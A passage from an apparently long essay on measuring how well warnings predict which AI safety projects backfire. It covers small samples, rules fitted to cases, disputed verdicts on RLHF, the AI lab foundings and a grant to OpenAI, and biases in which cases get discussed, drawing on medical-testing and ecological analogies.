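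That 82% also depends on the priors, which treat the two rates as unrelated. With a very broad warning, though, the two rates would tend to be close together. Someone who expects this should be less confident that the difference in the sample is real.

### When a count is zero

Suppose another scorer finds five harmless projects, and the warning marked none of them (this example is also invented). The observed false alarm rate is zero, but five projects are too few to show that the true rate is close to zero.

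If the true rate is *F*, the chance of no false alarms in five independent cases is (1 − *F*)⁵. This falls to 5% when *F* is 45%, so a one-sided 95% interval runs from zero to 45%. It is one-sided because the rate can't be lower than zero, and the whole 5% allowance for error goes to the upper end. For *n* cases, the upper limit is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, apply the same formula to early trials of medical treatments and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no bad effects. In one of their examples, a cancer drug can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also took a protective treatment and none lost their hearing, researchers could be 90% confident only that the rate was below 31%.

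For larger samples, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event. If none of *n* patients has had it, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. To show that a backfire warning's false alarm rate is below 5%, a scorer would need about 60 harmless projects, none of them marked. Showing that it is below 10% would still take 29.

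Zero counts also distort the likelihood ratio. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of zero, the ratio is infinite, and Bayes' rule applied literally would make every marked project certain to backfire. Putting a prior on each rate avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the prior. After zero false alarms in five cases, the mean false alarm rate is 1/7, or 14%, with a uniform prior, and 8% with a prior that adds half a case to each outcome. If the warning also caught 4 of 5 backfires and we use an invented base rate of 20%, a marked project has a 56% chance of backfiring under the first prior and 69% under the second.

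Statisticians call both of these priors "noninformative" because they are meant to add very little information. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, note that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when a count is zero. They also argue against using the upper limit as the best estimate out of caution, because the exaggerated rate can distort later decisions. If a scorer used 45% as the false alarm rate for backfire warnings, a mark would look like weaker evidence than it probably is, and a funder might go ahead with a harmful project as a result. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information to form the prior and keeping the whole range of uncertainty in the calculation.

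### Rules chosen to fit the cases

The calculations so far assume that someone settled on the warning before looking at the cases. But people often first study several projects that went wrong, then try out explanations and keep the one that fits.

Suppose 12 worthless rules each independently mark a project at random half the time. Any one rule has a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of marking all five backfires. The chance that none of the 12 does so is (31/32)¹², or about 68%, which leaves about a 32% chance that at least one does.

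Matching the warning in the main example is even easier. A random rule has a 12% chance of marking at least four of the five backfires and no more than three of the six other projects. With 12 such rules, there is a 79% chance that at least one does this well. A scorer who reported only that rule's 80% hit rate and 50% false alarm rate would seem to have modest evidence for it.

Real rules aren't independent. Two warnings about making AI more useful will mark many of the same projects, so the best of 12 such warnings is less likely to score well by luck than the best of 12 coin-flipping rules. But each warning can be worded in several ways, and the scorer may also try different lists of cases, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Few people record how many combinations they considered, so readers can't tell how much of the best warning's score is due to luck.

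A rule can be worthless even if it's the only one a researcher considered. Imagine that she reads about five backfires, notices that the people behind all five were unusually confident, and proposes "be wary of confident founders". Her rule flags all five because she based it on them. It would do so even if confidence had nothing to do with backfiring, so its perfect hit rate isn't evidence for it. The harmless projects could still count against the rule if she wrote it without looking at them, since many of their founders may have been confident too. But once she rewords the rule to exclude those founders, its false alarm rate isn't evidence either.

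New cases provide a real test of her rule. If it were no better than a coin flip, it would have only a 3% chance of marking all of the next five backfires. But AI safety researchers may have to wait years for five more cases that they agree are backfires.

*Leave-one-out* testing is a way to get more from the cases already available. The scorer removes one of the 11 projects, picks the rule that best fits the other ten, and checks whether that rule correctly sorts the removed project. She repeats this for each project. If the 12 rules mark projects at random, the chosen rule will sort the removed project correctly half the time on average, however well it fits the other ten. The procedure therefore removes the advantage a rule gets from being tested on a case that helped to select it.

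This works for a computer choosing from a fixed list, because the computer can repeat the choice without using the missing case. A person who invented a rule after reading about all 11 projects can't forget one of them and invent the rule again. If she uses the same rule in all 11 rounds, she just gets its original score. Leaving cases out also adds no new ones, so the final score still depends on five backfires, and it doesn't correct for how people chose the 11 projects.

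Related cases are another problem, because if the scorer leaves out OpenAI but keeps Anthropic, the remaining cases may reveal much of the answer. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) describes a similar mistake in research on language model tests. The test questions were variants of 100 school maths problems at different levels of difficulty. At first, Qiu split the questions at each level separately, using one set to make predictions and the other to check them. At least 28 of the roughly 35 original problems in the first set also appeared in the second at another level.

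Qiu repeated the analysis with each original problem confined to one set. The main predictions hardly changed, but for a harder measure, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 80% to 76% in the most concentrated test. The leak had therefore made the method look slightly better than it was. Someone scoring backfire warnings can prevent the same leak by leaving out a whole family of related cases at a time, but if the 11 projects belong to three families, this allows only three rounds of testing.

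### How many cases would be enough

The approximate number of cases needed to estimate a rate *p* within a margin *m* is:

number of cases = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

The required number of backfires is largest when *p* is 50%, so 50% is the cautious value to use when nobody knows the hit rate. A margin of 20 percentage points requires about 24 backfires, and halving the margin to 10 points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 96. Thulin gives a formula for the stricter Clopper-Pearson method, which raises the two numbers to about 29 and 106.

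These numbers cover only backfires. A scorer needs as many harmless cases to estimate the false alarm rate with the same precision. If she starts with a complete list of projects, the base rate of backfires determines how long the list must be to include enough of both.

| Margin for the hit rate | Backfires needed | Projects to examine if 20% backfire (invented) | Projects to examine if 5% backfire (invented) |
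|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 120 | 480 |
| 10 points | 96 | 480 | 1,920 |

Medical researchers face the same shortage of positive cases. *Binary diagnostic tests* describes a New Zealand study that screened 421 patients for depression with two spoken questions. Only 29 had depression. The questions identified 28 of those 29, yet the 95% interval for the hit rate ran from 83% to 99%. The interval for the false alarm rate, which came from the other 392 patients, was only about ten points wide.

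Showing that a warning is better than nothing takes fewer cases than measuring it precisely. If a scorer had four times as many cases as in the main example and saw the same rates, she would have 20 backfires and 24 other projects. The interval for the likelihood ratio would run from 1.01 to 2.5, which barely excludes 1. But she couldn't count on seeing exactly those rates. If the true rates were 80% and 50%, she would need about 45 cases of each kind for an 80% chance that the interval excluded 1.

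A large funder's grant records might provide such numbers, though the funder would need to include more grants if many went to the same people or depended on the same idea. In Qiu's analysis, for example, 40 programming tasks from two software projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

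## Scoring one warning when the verdicts are disputed

The best-known backfire warning is about usefulness, so it is a good one to test on real cases. Suppose it is worded "the work makes AI systems more useful, or draws money and talent into building them". The eight cases are RLHF research, the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a large grant to OpenAI, published interpretability research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and agent foundations.

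### A $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the grantmaker gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, which would give it some influence over safety and governance, but also thought the money was "likely beneficial" by itself.

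The warning clearly applied. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that OpenAI mostly worked on advancing the state of the art in AI, and it placed no restriction on the money. A critic on LessWrong later pointed out that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. On those figures, $10 million would have covered almost a third of the year's spending.

That doesn't show what the money changed. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's funds, addressed this in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion. He put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have raised money again sooner, and so created its for-profit company before 2019. If he is right, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's commercialization.

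Another participant asked whether OpenAI could have impressed Microsoft enough to get a $1 billion investment before running out of money. The participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. A laboratory that can afford only 30 draws then has a 26% chance of a breakthrough, and another $30 million raises this to 45%. For a laboratory that can already afford 300 draws, the extra $30 million raises the chance from 95% to 96%. OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, which suggests that it was closer to the second laboratory's position, provided it could have collected the pledges. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, rejected the analogy because investors there had responded to a good story and smaller milestones.

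The board seat is just as hard to assess. The LessWrong critic called its effect underwhelming, since OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 but couldn't keep him out. The critic also thought the grant had given OpenAI a reputation for safety and encouraged people to work there. A defender replied that prediction markets had given Altman a substantial chance of staying out, and that if he had, nobody would call the board seat a failure. This is a fair objection to judging a decision by how it happened to turn out, but it doesn't show that the grant lowered the risk.

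Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released in January 2023, before the board fired Altman. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but called the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also said people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

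### Interpretability, evaluations and agent foundations

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers. Their findings could also help engineers build better models. Schmied notes that people now raise this worry about interpretability and evaluations, but he doesn't say that either has backfired.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo praises the early interpretability work by Chris Olah's team at Anthropic but is less impressed by much of what followed. Sam Marks replied that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress. If they are right, some of this research achieved nothing, which isn't the same as backfiring. Marks prefers to judge such research by whether it helps with practical tasks. By that test, the most successful interpretability research is also the most likely to make AI more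 useful, and so the most likely to fit the warning.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone attack computer systems. They may warn governments and developers of a danger early, but they may also advertise what a model can do or teach developers how to get more out of it. Marks mentions that Ngo criticises Christiano for starting ARC Evals, an early group that ran such tests, but neither Marks nor Ngo says that the tests raised the risk.

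Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. Ngo thinks it is making very important progress and could help align AI systems built from neural networks. One early contributor sees little connection between the field and the AI that companies are building now, but on either view it hasn't backfired.

The warning seems to cover agent foundations, even though the research has produced no product. Ngo says that MIRI, the organisation most associated with the research, wanted to build AGI itself using it. MIRI also kept its research private by default because it worried about advancing capabilities, so its staff took the warning seriously.

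The next table counts the warning as applying only where the work directly improved products or went into an organisation that builds frontier AI.

| Action | Does the warning apply? | Critics | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF research | Yes | Backfired (Habryka) | Did not (Christiano) |
| Founding DeepMind | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Founding OpenAI | Yes | Backfired (Hoffman) | Did not (Karnofsky) |
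| Founding Anthropic | Yes | Backfired (a reader of Ngo's earlier post) | Did not (another reader) |
| Grant to OpenAI | Yes | Backfired (the LessWrong critic) | Did not (Karnofsky) |
| Published interpretability research | Borderline, counted as no | Did not (Ngo, on the early work) | Unknown |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Borderline, counted as no | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agent foundations | Borderline, counted as no | Did not (Ngo) | Unknown |

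Several of these entries are firmer than what people said. The critic of Anthropic only implied that the world would be better without it, and Ngo praised two fields as science without estimating their effect on risk. He isn't listed as a critic of RLHF because he says he can't tell whether speeding AI up was bad. DeepMind is listed as unknown because people have attacked and defended the three laboratories as a group but haven't judged its founding separately.

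Nobody could fill in the second column without already knowing the outcome, either. Habryka recalls arguing for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, but he wrote this down after ChatGPT launched.

### Three scores for one warning

Under the critics' known verdicts, the warning has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0%, because it marked all four actions they think backfired and neither of the two they think did not. The defenders' known verdicts cover four actions, all of which they judge harmless. The warning marked all four, so its false alarm rate under these verdicts is 100%. Its hit rate is undefined because these verdicts include no backfires.

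Both scores could vary widely because some verdicts are unknown. Depending on how DeepMind and evaluations turned out, the critics' hit rate could be from 80% to 100% and their false alarm rate from 0% to 33%. If the defenders think all four of their unknown cases were harmless too, their false alarm rate falls to 5/8, or 63%. Their hit rate is 100% if they think only DeepMind backfired and 0% if they think only evaluations did.

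These calculations also force every verdict to be yes or no. Someone who is unsure can give each action a probability of having backfired and let it count partly in each column. An action with a probability of 40% counts as 0.4 of a backfire and 0.6 of a harmless case. The two rates become:

expected hit rate = sum of backfire probabilities over marked cases / sum over all cases

expected false alarm rate = sum of (1 − backfire probability) over marked cases / sum over all cases

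Each formula divides one expected count by another, which only approximates the expected rate. The difference matters little compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities. The probabilities in the next table are invented.

| Action | Marked? | Probability of backfire (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF research | Yes | 40% |
| Founding DeepMind | Yes | 50% |
| Founding OpenAI | Yes | 60% |
| Founding Anthropic | Yes | 50% |
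| Grant to OpenAI | Yes | 40% |
| Published interpretability research | No | 10% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | No | 20% |
| Agent foundations | No | 10% |

The probabilities add up to 2.4 for the marked cases and 2.8 for all eight, so the expected hit rate is 2.4/2.8, or 86%. The marked cases contain 2.6 of the 5.2 expected harmless actions, so the false alarm rate is 50%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so with these numbers the warning is modestly informative, but reasonable people would start with different probabilities.

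### Which cases move the result most

To find out which disagreements matter, a scorer can change one judgement at a time and leave the rest alone.

| Change to the invented example | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Founding OpenAI certainly backfired | 88% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Founding OpenAI certainly did not | 82% | 55% | 1.5 |
| Interpretability certainly backfired | 65% | 60% | 1.1 |
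| Interpretability certainly did not | 89% | 49% | 1.8 |
| The warning also marks interpretability and evaluations | 96% | 83% | 1.2 |
| All five marked cases have half the probability | 75% | 59% | 1.3 |
| All five marked cases have a probability of 80% | 91% | 28% | 3.3 |

Fully settling the argument about OpenAI would still leave the ratio between 1.5 and 1.9, whichever way it went. If interpretability research turned out to have backfired, the ratio would fall to 1.1, and it would fall almost as far if agent foundations or evaluations had. So few backfires are expected among the unmarked cases that one more changes the hit rate a great deal. Yet people have written far less about whether these three fields backfired than about RLHF and the laboratories.

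The warning's wording affects the ratio about as much. If the warning covers anything that might help engineers, it also marks interpretability and evaluations, and the ratio drops to 1.2. If it covers agent foundations as well, it marks everything and the ratio is exactly 1.

The last two rows change five verdicts together, because all five depend on whether speeding up AI raised the risk. The ratio is 1.3 or 3.3 depending on the answer, a wider range than any single case produces.

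### When verdicts are wrong at random

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they study a new test for a disease that no existing test can diagnose with certainty. Without a definitive test, called a gold standard, they have to compare the new test with diagnoses that are sometimes wrong, and a good test can look bad because it disagrees with the wrong ones.

The size of this error depends on how accurate the judges are. Let *s* be the share of real backfires that they recognise and *c* the share of harmless actions that they correctly clear. As before, *B* is the base rate, and *H* and *F* are the warning's true hit rate and false alarm rate. If the judges' mistakes have nothing to do with which actions the warning marked, then:

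apparent hit rate = (*H* × *s* × *B* + *F* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *B*)) / (*s* × *B* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *B*))

The denominator is the share of all actions that the judges call backfires, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share of all actions that the judges call backfires and the warning also marks.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 actions backfire (a base rate of 20%), and the warning has a true hit rate of 80% and a true false alarm rate of 30%. The judges are right about 80% of each kind of action. They correctly label 160 of the 200 real backfires, but they also label 160 of the 800 harmless actions as backfires, so half of the actions on their list are harmless. The warning flagged 128 of the real backfires on that list (80%) and 48 of the harmless actions (30%). Its apparent hit rate is therefore 176 out of 320, or 55%.

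The apparent false alarm rate rises a little, to 33%, because the judges cleared some actions that really were backfires. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.7. The next table uses the same warning and judges but changes the base rate.

| Base rate (invented) | Apparent hit rate | Apparent false alarm rate | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 55% | 33% | 1.7 |
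| 5% | 39% | 31% | 1.3 |

When backfires are rare, most actions are harmless, and even careful judges will condemn many of them by mistake. Avoiding these mistakes therefore helps much more than catching every backfire. In the 20% example, if judges recognised every backfire but still condemned a fifth of the harmless actions, the apparent hit rate would rise only from 55% to 58%. If they never condemned a harmless action, it would rise to the true 80%, even if they still missed a fifth of the backfires.

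If someone knew *s* and *c*, she could run the calculation backwards and recover the true rates. For the eight cases above, nobody does.

### When the verdict already contains the warning

The formula assumes that judges' mistakes are independent of the warning. This is doubtful for the usefulness warning, and the resulting error makes that warning look better than it is.

Suppose doctors want to evaluate a new blood test for heart failure, and a panel decides which patients have the disease by reading their full records. If the records include the blood test results, the panel will tend to diagnose heart failure where the result was positive. The test will then agree with the diagnosis partly because the panel relied on it. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias.

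Judges of AI safety work do something similar when they reason that RLHF backfired because it made AI more useful and useful AI attracts investment. Habryka's $10 billion estimate of ChatGPT's harm, for instance, was a sum of extra investment in building AI, which is also what triggers the warning. A verdict based on that estimate will match the warning whether or not the investment raised the risk.

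An invented example shows how much this can add. A worthless warning marks 10 of 20 actions, and 3 of the marked actions and 3 of the unmarked ones backfired. The judges can't tell which actions were marked or which backfired, but they believe acceleration is usually harmful, so they condemn 6 of the marked actions and only 2 of the unmarked ones. The warning's apparent hit rate is 6/8, or 75%, and its apparent false alarm rate is 4/12, or 33%, so its likelihood ratio appears to be 2.25 instead of 1.

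If acceleration does raise the risk, the judges' method will often give the right answer. But their score can't count as evidence that acceleration raises the risk, because they assumed it at the start. The probabilities for the eight cases have the same flaw if someone gave interpretability a probability of 10% mainly because it does little to speed up AI.

Defenders can make the reverse mistake. If they start out believing that acceleration is harmless, they will clear most marked actions, and the warning will seem to give mostly false alarms.

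Some evidence is less affected by this problem. The LessWrong critic complained that the grant to OpenAI bought little influence and made the company look safer than it was. Both complaints could be true even if the grant didn't accelerate AI development. A scorer can ask judges to distinguish such reasons from those that depend on acceleration, and can calculate separate scores for people who think acceleration is dangerous and people who don't. If the warning scores well only for the first group, most of its apparent accuracy comes from the assumption that acceleration is dangerous.

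Incorporation bias and random mistakes push the likelihood ratio in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Estimating how accurate the judges are

Statisticians have found ways to estimate the accuracy of several judges without ever learning the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used the example of five anaesthetists who graded 45 patients on their fitness for an anaesthetic. Nobody knew the correct grades. Applied to backfire, the method goes like this:

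1. Make a first guess at each action's true status, for instance by taking the share of judges who say it backfired.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out how often each judge misses a backfire or condemns a harmless action.
3. Estimate each action's status again, giving more weight to the judges who now appear more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

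Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out when two tests are enough to estimate the base rate and both tests' error rates. Two judges who each say yes or no can give four combinations of answers. The four shares must add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely, which is too few to estimate five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each judge). But if the same judges assess two groups with different base rates, there are six free shares and six unknowns, and the problem can be solved. Hui and Walter's example was a pair of skin tests for tuberculosis, used in two populations with different rates of the disease.

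Both methods assume that the judges' mistakes are independent among cases with the same true answer. If an action was harmless, a judge must be no more likely to condemn it when another judge has. Hui and Walter's method also requires each judge to be equally accurate in both groups. Research grants and new laboratories might serve as the two groups for backfire, but a judge who is good at assessing grants may be poor at assessing laboratories. Dawid and Skene's method gives each judge one set of error rates for every case, whether famous or obscure.

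The hardest assumption to defend here is that the judges are independent. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would all agree on only 52% of cases. If three judges agree on everything because they share a theory about acceleration, the method will produce accuracy estimates close to 100% for all three.

Wrongly treating judges as independent can also cause a large error in a single case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of actions backfire and three judges, each 80% accurate, all say that a particular action did. If the judges are independent, each verdict multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 16, a probability of 94%. If all three repeat one opinion, the odds rise only to 1, a probability of 50%.

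The people who have judged these cases are not independent of one another. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei were its technical advisers, that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano later defended RLHF, Karnofsky defended the grant, and Dario and Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. The critics also draw on one another. In *What just happened?*, Ngo relies on Habryka's reply to Christiano and refers readers to Hoffman's and Alexander's early objections to OpenAI. These connections don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but counting how many people hold each verdict would count some arguments several times.

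The method also has a problem when two camps disagree about every case. If a critic and a defender gave opposite verdicts on all four of the actions they both judged, the data would be the same whichever of them was always right. Adding two more critics with the same opinions would make the method favor the critics' verdicts, and adding defenders would reverse this, so the result would depend on which camp had more participants.

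A better check is to give the judges some cases with known answers. They could read the plans for experiments in which researchers trained a model with and without a safety technique, and say which techniques they think backfired before they see the results. Comparing their answers with the results would give their error rates without relying on how often they agree with one another. Those rates might not apply to judgments about the founding of a laboratory, but if a judge did no better than chance on the experiments, that would be a good reason to discount her verdict on OpenAI.

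## How the choice of cases people discuss distorts the score

Even judges who are never wrong can only judge the cases they are given. In AI safety, those cases mostly come from essays, forum arguments and interviews. People remember projects that went dramatically wrong, and they have little reason to mention a grant that paid for two years of useful, uneventful research. In the best-known story about backfiring, which is probably fiction, officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the area ended up with more snakes than before. People would be less likely to repeat the story if the bounty had worked.

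### Collapses that happened by chance

Ecologists have a similar problem when they try to predict whether a lake or an animal population is near a tipping point, where it would suddenly change to a different state. In theory, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its fluctuations grow (rising variance) and each measurement more closely resembles the one before (rising autocorrelation). Ecologists can rarely experiment on whole lakes or coral reefs, so they often test these signals on records of past collapses. Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutors fallacy*, recalls suspecting that such records might be full of collapses that happened by chance, and that these might look as if warning signals had preceded them.

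To test this, Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that collapses if it falls below a certain size. Conditions never got worse, so the population was not approaching a tipping point, but random births and deaths could still push it below the threshold by chance. They ran 20,000 simulations and kept only those in which this happened.

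Boettiger and Hastings calculated the variance and autocorrelation for the period just before each collapse, using a moving window half as long as the record, and used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure whether each was rising. They did the same for the full set of histories. Rising trends were more common before the chance collapses than in the full set, so the signals often seemed to indicate a tipping point that the population wasn't approaching. They concluded that testing warning signals only on known collapses produces too many false positives. Experiments that follow many similar systems, whether or not they collapse, avoid this problem.

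Their title refers to a mistake people make in court. A prosecutor shows that the evidence is what we would expect if the defendant were guilty, and the jury concludes that he is almost certainly guilty. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example in which the evidence had a 99.6% chance of appearing if the suspect was guilty, about 250 times its chance if he was innocent. But if he was one of 1,001 equally likely suspects (an invented number), the probability of guilt would be only 20%. Similarly, a funder can't work out how likely the next marked project is to backfire just from knowing that a warning marked nearly every known backfire.

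Another ecologist, Drake, concluded more hopefully from the simulation that if the signals rise before chance collapses, perhaps they can be used to forecast them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the same pattern comes before any unusually large swing. They ran a second model that could not collapse because it had only one stable state, and picked out the histories with large swings. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise in those too. Large chance swings are rare but fast, and a quantity that moves quickly in one direction looks both more variable and more autocorrelated.

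Simulated populations aren't evidence about AI safety, but people can make the same mistake in that field. A project usually needs money and attention to do a lot of harm or a lot of good. The rule "be wary of projects that attract a lot of money" would therefore probably flag most famous successes as well as most famous backfires, but someone looking only at a list of backfires couldn't see that it flags the successes too.

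*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that stock market prices had become more variable before every known crash, a hit rate of 100%. When the researchers also examined lesser-known periods of rising prices, they found seven strong increases in variability that no crash followed.

### How discussion changes the numbers

In a made-up example, 10 of 100 actions backfired. A backfire warning was given for 6 of those 10 and for 27 of the 90 harmless actions. People discuss most of the backfires that had a warning, because they did harm and someone can say they saw it coming. They discuss fewer of the backfires that had no warning and hardly any of the harmless actions, though the harmless actions that had a warning attract some controversy.

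| Invented example | Actions | Share people discuss | Expected number in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, backfired | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Unmarked, backfired | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Marked, harmless | 27 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Unmarked, harmless | 63 | 2% | 1.3 |

Scoring only the discussed actions gives very different results from scoring all 100, even with the same correct verdicts.

| Measure | All 100 actions | Discussed actions only |
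|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 65% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 73% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 68% |
| Predictive value | 18% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1.07 |

People are nine times as likely to discuss a marked project that backfired as a false alarm, which raises the predictive value from 18% to 67% among the cases discussed. A reader of these discussions would think that two in three marked projects do harm, when fewer than one in five do.

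The likelihood ratio falls almost to 1 for a different reason. People discuss harmless actions mainly when a warning has made them controversial, so most of the harmless actions they mention had warnings. Warnings then seem almost as common for harmless actions as for harmful ones. The same discussions would lead a supporter who quotes the predictive value to overrate the warnings and a critic who quotes the likelihood ratio to underrate them.

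The error in the score depends on the selection rates. Someone looking for false alarms, such as the 88 alleged ones in health and environmental regulation, will find many more of them than someone looking for disasters.

### When choosing by outcome is harmless

Medical researchers often choose cases by their outcome on purpose. To study a rare disease, they may recruit 100 people who have it and 100 who don't, then compare how often a test is positive in each group. Their estimate of the test's hit rate will be right on average if the patients they recruit are as likely to test positive as other people with the disease.

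The same condition applies to backfire warnings. Suppose people discuss 80% of backfires and 5% of harmless actions, whether or not the warning marked them. In the example above, they would discuss 4.8 marked backfires and 3.2 unmarked ones, so the hit rate would still be 60%. The false alarm rate would still be 30%, and the likelihood ratio would still be 2.

But the predictive value would be 78%, even further from the true 18%. Predictive value depends on how common backfires are, and a scorer who chooses cases by their outcome sets that frequency herself. She has to get the base rate from another source and put it into Bayes' rule. With a base rate of 10%, the prior odds are 10 to 90, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives 20 to 90, or the correct 18%.

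Discussion of AI safety probably doesn't meet this condition. A backfire that someone predicted makes a better argument than one nobody foresaw, and hindsight bias makes it easy to believe that a warning applied. Both effects could make the hit rate too high. But an unforeseen disaster might attract more interest because it is surprising, which would make the hit rate too low.

### Warnings that people heed

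If a funder rejects a proposal because of a warning, the project never happens, so nobody can score the warning. It may have prevented a disaster or blocked something useful. Heeding warnings selectively can also distort the score for the projects that go ahead.

Suppose a warning marks 40 of 100 proposals, and funders drop the 20 marked proposals that look most dangerous. The numbers are invented.

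| | Would backfire | Would not backfire | Went ahead and backfired | Went ahead and did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 12 | 28 | 2 | 18 |
| Unmarked | 6 | 54 | 6 | 54 |

For all 100 proposals, the warning has a hit rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 34%, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Among the 80 that went ahead, both rates are 25% and the ratio is 1. The warning looks worthless in this smaller group because the funders used it well. They prevented ten backfires but also stopped ten harmless projects, and neither number appears in the record.

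MIRI's decision to keep its research private for fear of helping AI developers is a real example of a heeded warning. Nobody knows what would have happened if MIRI had published everything. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts, the researcher Ajeya Cotra criticised this secrecy. Part of the case against it was that secret research gets little outside feedback and that people with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. MIRI's silence may therefore suggest that its results were unimpressive. If so, publishing them would have done little harm and the warning was a false alarm, but someone who thinks MIRI was unusually disciplined could reject this inference.

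### Verification bias

Medical studies also include patients whose true condition nobody checks, though these are usually the patients with normal test results. Doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks fine. Measuring a scan's accuracy only on patients who had a biopsy causes an error called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme for 500 people.

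| Scan result (hypothetical) | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases of disease, a hit rate of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so most of the disease in that group went unnoticed. The last column applies a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It assumes that the rate of disease found by biopsy also holds for the other patients with the same scan result. For backfire warnings, the formula would be:

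corrected hit rate = (*M* × *p*) / (*M* × *p* + *U* × *q*)

*M* and *U* are the numbers of marked and unmarked actions. *p* is the share of judged marked actions that backfired, and *q* is the share of judged unmarked actions that did. In the screening example, the formula gives 67/117, or 57%. The same correction reduces the false alarm rate from 42% to 9%, so the likelihood ratio rises from 2.2 to 6.6.

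Correcting for unverified patients can lower a test's score as well as raise it. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which used real data on a needle test for breast cancer, the correction lowered the hit rate from 97% to 86% and cut the test's very high likelihood ratio by more than half.

The correction works only if doctors choose whom to check based on the test result and nothing else related to the disease. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can't test this assumption with their data, because the information that would contradict it is missing. When the assumption holds, the predictive value needs no correction. In the screening example, two-thirds of the patients with abnormal scans have cancer, whether we count only those who had a biopsy or use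 the estimate for everyone.

The three ways of selecting cases therefore affect different measures:

| What decides whether a case gets a verdict | Hit rate and false alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether it backfired | Unbiased | Biased |
| Only whether the warning marked it | Biased | Unbiased |
| Both | Usually biased | Usually biased |

Discussion of AI safety probably depends on both, so the Begg-Greenes correction can make the distortion worse. Applied to the 11 or so discussed actions in the invented example, it would assume that the other 89 backfired at the same rate, and so estimate that 63 of the 100 actions backfired, when only 10 did. The correction also can't recover what would have happened if people had ignored the warnings they heeded. In the example where funders dropped 20 proposals, it would assume that those were as safe as the marked proposals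 they approved, and estimate that 4 of the 40 marked proposals would have backfired, when the true number was 12.

Small numbers also make the corrected hit rate unstable. If the biopsies of people with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the rate would have been 77%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected hit rate of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

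### Which AI safety cases people name

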